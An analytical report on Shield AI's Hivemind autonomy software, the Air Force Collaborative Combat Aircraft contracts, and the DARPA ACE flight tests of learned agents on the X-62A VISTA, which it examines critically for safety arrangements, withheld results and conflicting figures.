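Shield AI now sells Hivemind to other companies and uses it on its own drones. Shield AI's *Hivemind Enterprise* describes a package of four parts. EdgeOS runs the software on the aircraft's computer, and Pilot is a catalogue of ready-made abilities such as mapping, tracking and route planning. Forge has tools for designing and testing, and Commander connects the aircraft to a customer's command systems. According to Fortune (2025), Shield AI still had to convince established defence companies that Hivemind could do more than fly Shield AI's own drone.

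The aerospace company Honeywell's experience with Hivemind is some evidence against that doubt. Honeywell achieved autonomous flight after six weeks instead of an estimated 54, according to a joint statement covered in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026). Its engineers started training on the software in late April 2026 and flew a small multirotor drone by mid-June. In a demonstration on 8 July, the drone took off, followed a route, avoided a no-fly zone and returned.

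The dates fit the six-week figure, but the 54 weeks are an estimate of what would have happened without Hivemind, and the coverage doesn't explain its basis. The drone's tasks were also basic, and Hivemind largely supplied them ready-made. Honeywell then spent three more months on its own model for detecting and tracking targets, which it demonstrated in October with two aircraft. The case is decent evidence that Hivemind saves a newcomer time, but it has no documented connection to Heron's work.

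The US Navy has flown Hivemind on a jet, the BQM-177A target drone. In January 2026, the Navy's aviation command reported that, after 16 months of work, it had completed its first mission with a fully autonomous aircraft beyond the sight of the remote-control operator (NAVAIR, 2026).

The biggest opportunity for Hivemind is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, under which the Air Force is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside its crewed fighters. In February 2026, Singsit's *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (2026) reported that the Air Force had chosen Shield AI early that year as a software provider for the development phase. Later that month, Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) announced that Hivemind had met all the goals of its first flight on one of the new jets. Anduril,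 which makes that jet, also competes with Shield AI to supply the software.

By July, Shield AI had gone on to win a production contract, according to Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software*. The contract focuses on getting several aircraft to work together under human supervision. Shield AI is one of six companies in the pool of suppliers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, and one of three, with Anduril and Collins Aerospace, that received money for the first of two six-month competitive phases. The Air Force plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. It owns the standard that connects the software to the aircraft, so it can switch suppliers without redesigning the jets, and it will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets operators' needs.

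Shield AI said that Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation on 26 October 2026, according to Comoglio (2026) in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that it was the first such flight by the programme's aircraft, and that they also practised tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Heron's training methods might have helped to produce these tactics, but Falco's own skills would have been of little use because it had learned to fight alone, at close range and with a gun.

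## Flight tests of learned agents on the X-62A

Machine-learning agents first controlled a fighter's flight path in December 2022, seventeen months after Shield AI bought Heron. Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, gave that date in a video that DefenseScoop covered in *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The aircraft was the school's X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 based at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Shield AI was one of several organisations that supplied agents.

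### How outside software flies the jet

Since the 1990s, the jet has mimicked other aircraft so that test pilots can feel how a transport plane or a business jet handles while sitting in a fighter. The Air Force Research Laboratory spent $15 million preparing it for autonomous flight. The upgrade installed two systems. The VISTA Simulation System, which the aviation company Calspan designed, makes the jet respond to its controls as another aircraft would. Lockheed Martin's System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, or SACS, lets outside software supply the control inputs.

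An agent on the X-62A flies a simulated aircraft, and the jet copies its motion. In the first tests, the simulated aircraft was itself an F-16. The simulation was still useful because it removes slight differences in performance between individual F-16s, as Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023) explains.

The same article describes a typical flight. A pilot takes the jet to the right altitude and speed. The person in the front seat loads the simulation, uses a tablet to load an agent into SACS, and hands over control with a button. An F-16 instructor pilot sits in the back seat and has special training for this aircraft, which only three people had at the time. The instructor can switch off the agent and the simulation at any moment, returning the jet to normal F-16 controls.

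The jet also does this automatically if it leaves its "safety sandbox", a set of limits the team chooses in advance. The simulation system runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan, so the jet can always return to its normal controls.

These arrangements meant the agents could be tested without being certified. Valpiani said there was no civil or military route to certify machine-learning agents for systems on which safe flight depends, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The X-62A's arrangements don't solve this problem for an uncrewed jet, which has no safety pilot.

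The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, built the software that connected every team's agent to the X-62A. APL says the software also simulated the weapons and implemented the training rules.

Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that an ACE agent controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, but received the opponent's state directly instead of working it out from sensor data. Search estimates that this state may include fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data per second. The ACE flights could show whether an agent could handle a real jet, but they did little to answer the objection that Falco had won with perfect information.

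### Why DARPA skipped the small aircraft

DARPA had planned to test the ACE agents on small uncrewed aircraft before a full-size jet. Because the X-62A was available, DARPA skipped that stage and saved "a year or more", according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

Using the X-62A instead of small drones seems to have been a good decision. Heron had wanted to start with drones because crashes of small aircraft are cheap, but on the X-62A the safety pilot and the sandbox can stop a mistake before it causes a crash. Small drones would also have taught the teams less about fighters. *Search* argues that fighters' speed and manoeuvrability would probably invalidate conclusions drawn from simulations of small drones, and the same problem applies to real drone flights. The disadvantage of the X-62A is that the sandbox stops an agent's worst mistakes,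 so nobody sees how they would have ended.

### The first flights and what differed from simulation

The Air Force Research Laboratory reported 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and the laboratory's own programme, Autonomous Air Combat Operations. The laboratory's agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, while the ACE agents dogfought computer-controlled opponents. Engineers could switch from one programme's agents to the other's in minutes, and several times both programmes flew within hours of each other.

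Breaking Defense dates the first flights to 9 December, after a delay, and reports about eight flights for ACE and six for the laboratory by 16 December, for a total of about 14 rather than the official 12. The official dates may include ground tests, which could explain the difference in dates but not in the number of flights.

EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each flew agents for ACE. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who by then managed the programme for DARPA, said there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences.

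In one example from its early flights, Shield AI says its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, which made the engagements difficult to fly. Pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the opponent, and engineers added it as a constraint in training. The company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures. The fault resembles Falco's tendency to attack at very short range, which had been an advantage under the contest's rules. It could equally have come from the new training, since rewarding any agent for kills encourages it to close in quickly.

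Pilots and engineers reviewed each flight, changed the training and flew again, often without waiting for the next formal test period. Before allowing an agent to fly, Shield AI expected it to have a kill rate above 90% when it started with the advantage and a death rate below 10% when it started on the defensive. The company also checked beforehand how smoothly the agent maneuvered and how accurately it used the gun.

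By September 2023, the ACE team had made 21 test flights in three test periods. The team reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Shield AI's staff said in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that in one four-week period the team changed more than 30,000 lines and adjusted up to 8 million neural network parameters per agent.

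The numbers are good evidence that the X-62A let the team work quickly, but weak evidence of how much the agents improved. The changed lines of code probably include a lot besides the agents, since the Johns Hopkins laboratory mentions changes to test points, control laws and other software on the jet.

Search attributes ACE's progress to tens of millions of dollars, years of specialised software and hardware, and hundreds of experts.

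### Dogfights against a crewed F-16

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. The engagements took place over a couple of weeks, and in some of them one aircraft started at a disadvantage.

An official said in DARPA's video that the aircraft got "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". She did not say whether this was each jet's speed or the speed at which they approached each other. The Washington Times (2024) gave this as the X-62A's own speed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the jet flew at Mach 2.

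The 1,200 mph figure was almost certainly a closing speed. Two jets flying nose to nose at 600 mph each close at 1,200 mph. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that the X-62A flew at more than 550 mph in a later dogfight. A jet at 1,200 mph would also turn too widely to dogfight well, because the radius of a turn grows with the square of the speed. A level turn at 9 g has a radius of about half a mile at 600 mph and about two miles at 1,200 mph. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in 1.1 seconds if neither turned away.

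### Safety rules and interventions

Falco had been free to risk collisions in the simulator, but the agents on the X-62A had to avoid the ground and other aircraft and follow the training rules that protect human pilots. They also had to respect limits on where they could use their simulated weapons and ensure a clear line of fire. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the earlier simulations had no rules "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. The team added these rules before the live flights.

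According to Shield AI, the conditions for calling off an engagement included the X-62A descending below 10,000 feet or coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. The minimum altitude was ten times the AlphaDogfight Trials' minimum. The minimum separation was twice what Air Force training rules require, and it ruled out the most damaging part of Falco's head-on gun attack.

Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to switch off the agent during the dogfights. Hefron said the same of the flights leading up to them. A speaker in DARPA's video said there were no violations of the training rules.

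This is a good record for 21 flights, but the official accounts don't include the number of times the sandbox automatically disengaged an agent. A safety pilot doesn't need to intervene if the software already has. Shield AI also describes its goal as "near-zero" safety violations, which is a weaker standard than zero.

ACE's purpose was to get pilots to trust the agents, and a clean safety record does not show that they did. DARPA studied trust separately, with test pilots in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. Cockpit sensors measured the pilots' physical responses to help gauge whether they trusted the AI to fight while they concentrated on managing a larger battle. DARPA's announcement describes the method but gives no results.

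### The undisclosed result and Kendall's flight

Officials have not said who won the dogfights of September 2023. They withheld the agents' win/loss ratio for "national security" reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), and Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the outcome was classified. He also argued that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. A single score would indeed mix engagements that started evenly with others that gave one side an advantage. But DARPA could have reported the results for each kind of start, so it is the secrecy that prevents outsiders from judging the agents.

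In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, then Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He credited the AI's faster reactions, but did not say whether he meant simulated or real fights.

On 2 May 2024, Kendall flew in the X-62A's front seat against a crewed F-16, with a safety pilot behind him. The flight lasted about an hour. The jet pulled 5 g, and the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other, half the closest distance reported from the previous September. Kendall started the agents with a button on his stick in 10 or a dozen situations. Hatch and Kozaitis write in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight. Because Kendall used the button, this can hardly be literally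 true, and they presumably mean the times when an agent was flying.

Kendall called the contest "roughly an even fight" between the AI and a very good pilot with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall*. He thought the AI would have done better against a less experienced pilot. This is the most informative public statement about how well the agents fought in the air. Kendall strongly supported the technology, which makes his modest verdict more believable, but it is one passenger's impression of about a dozen engagements. Copp reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gave no scores. Brandon Tseng had claimed a 99.9% win rate for Shield AI's software, which is far better than an even fight.

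### Whose agents flew

DARPA's announcement of the December 2022 flights lists Shield AI but does not mention Heron or Falco. The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023) notes the omission. Heron was by then a division of Shield AI, so the omission is not surprising, but it means the official record does not connect the contest winner with the jet.

DARPA's list of four developers does not include a team from the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Search reports that this team joined ACE in 2022 and trained a different type of neural network, a "liquid time-constant" network, which flew live within six months.

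Shield AI has been fairly careful in describing its own part. It told The Aviationist that it was "one of the companies" whose agent flew with Kendall on board, and declined to give more detail about the agents on the X-62A. It later described offensive and defensive manoeuvres against a crewed F-16, but did not say which flights or engagements its agent flew. The official announcements also do not specify which teams' agents flew in which of the September 2023 dogfights.

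Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* states that the laboratory's algorithms and those of other developers commanded the jet before and during Kendall's flight. Kendall said he saw three versions of the technology, which could mean agents from different developers or several versions from one developer.

Shield AI also told The Aviationist that it was the only AI company DARPA kept for ACE's final phase, in a competition based on technical performance. The claim is consistent with the laboratory's account, because the laboratory is not a company. If the claim is true, DARPA's choice is the best public evidence that Shield AI's agents outperformed those of its commercial rivals.

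Easley's article is still the main evidence linking Shield AI's agent to Falco. Shield AI republished the article on its website in October 2024, so the company was apparently satisfied with its account.

### Missile evasion and live sensor data

Agents have since flown the X-62A on other tasks. In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade incoming missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that the project aimed to show that agents could learn in simplified, randomised simulations and then transfer their skills to the real jet.

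Randomising a simulation means changing its details from one run to the next. An agent then can't rely on the quirks of any one version, and the real aircraft is more likely to fall within the range of conditions the agent has learned to handle. The Aviationist (2026) quotes a statement claiming "robust sim-to-real transfer" in more than 100 test points. The result is encouraging for a cheap way of training, but the claim doesn't include a success rate.

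In April 2026, tests of the X-62A took up target tracking, which the ACE flights had left aside. The aircraft carried an infrared pod, which detects and tracks other aircraft without radar. The pod tracked a crewed T-38 jet trainer and passed the data to an agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept it. The X-62A made 27 such intercepts in eight flights during a test programme called HAVE HEAT. Previous tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, an Air Force spokesman said that people locked on to the target while the AI flew in the 2024 dogfights, but that the AI locked on by itself in the new tests.

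However, an intercept is easier than a dogfight because the agent has to reach a good position but doesn't have to outfly an opponent who is trying to do the same. The announcements do not report whether the T-38 tried to escape or how many attempts failed. Search points out that infrared sensors can also lose a target that does not stand out against the sky, and it is unclear how often the agent had to deal with that.

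The agents in HAVE HEAT came from Lockheed Martin, the runner-up to Heron in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) says integrating them with the jet and testing them on the ground took three months.

A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's agent on the X-62A and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes the agent only as "non-prime, third-party", meaning it came from outside the big defence contractors. Shield AI would fit that description, but so would many other companies.

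The Air Force is adding a radar to the X-62A. It expects to finish the installation and some limited flight tests by the end of 2026, and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.
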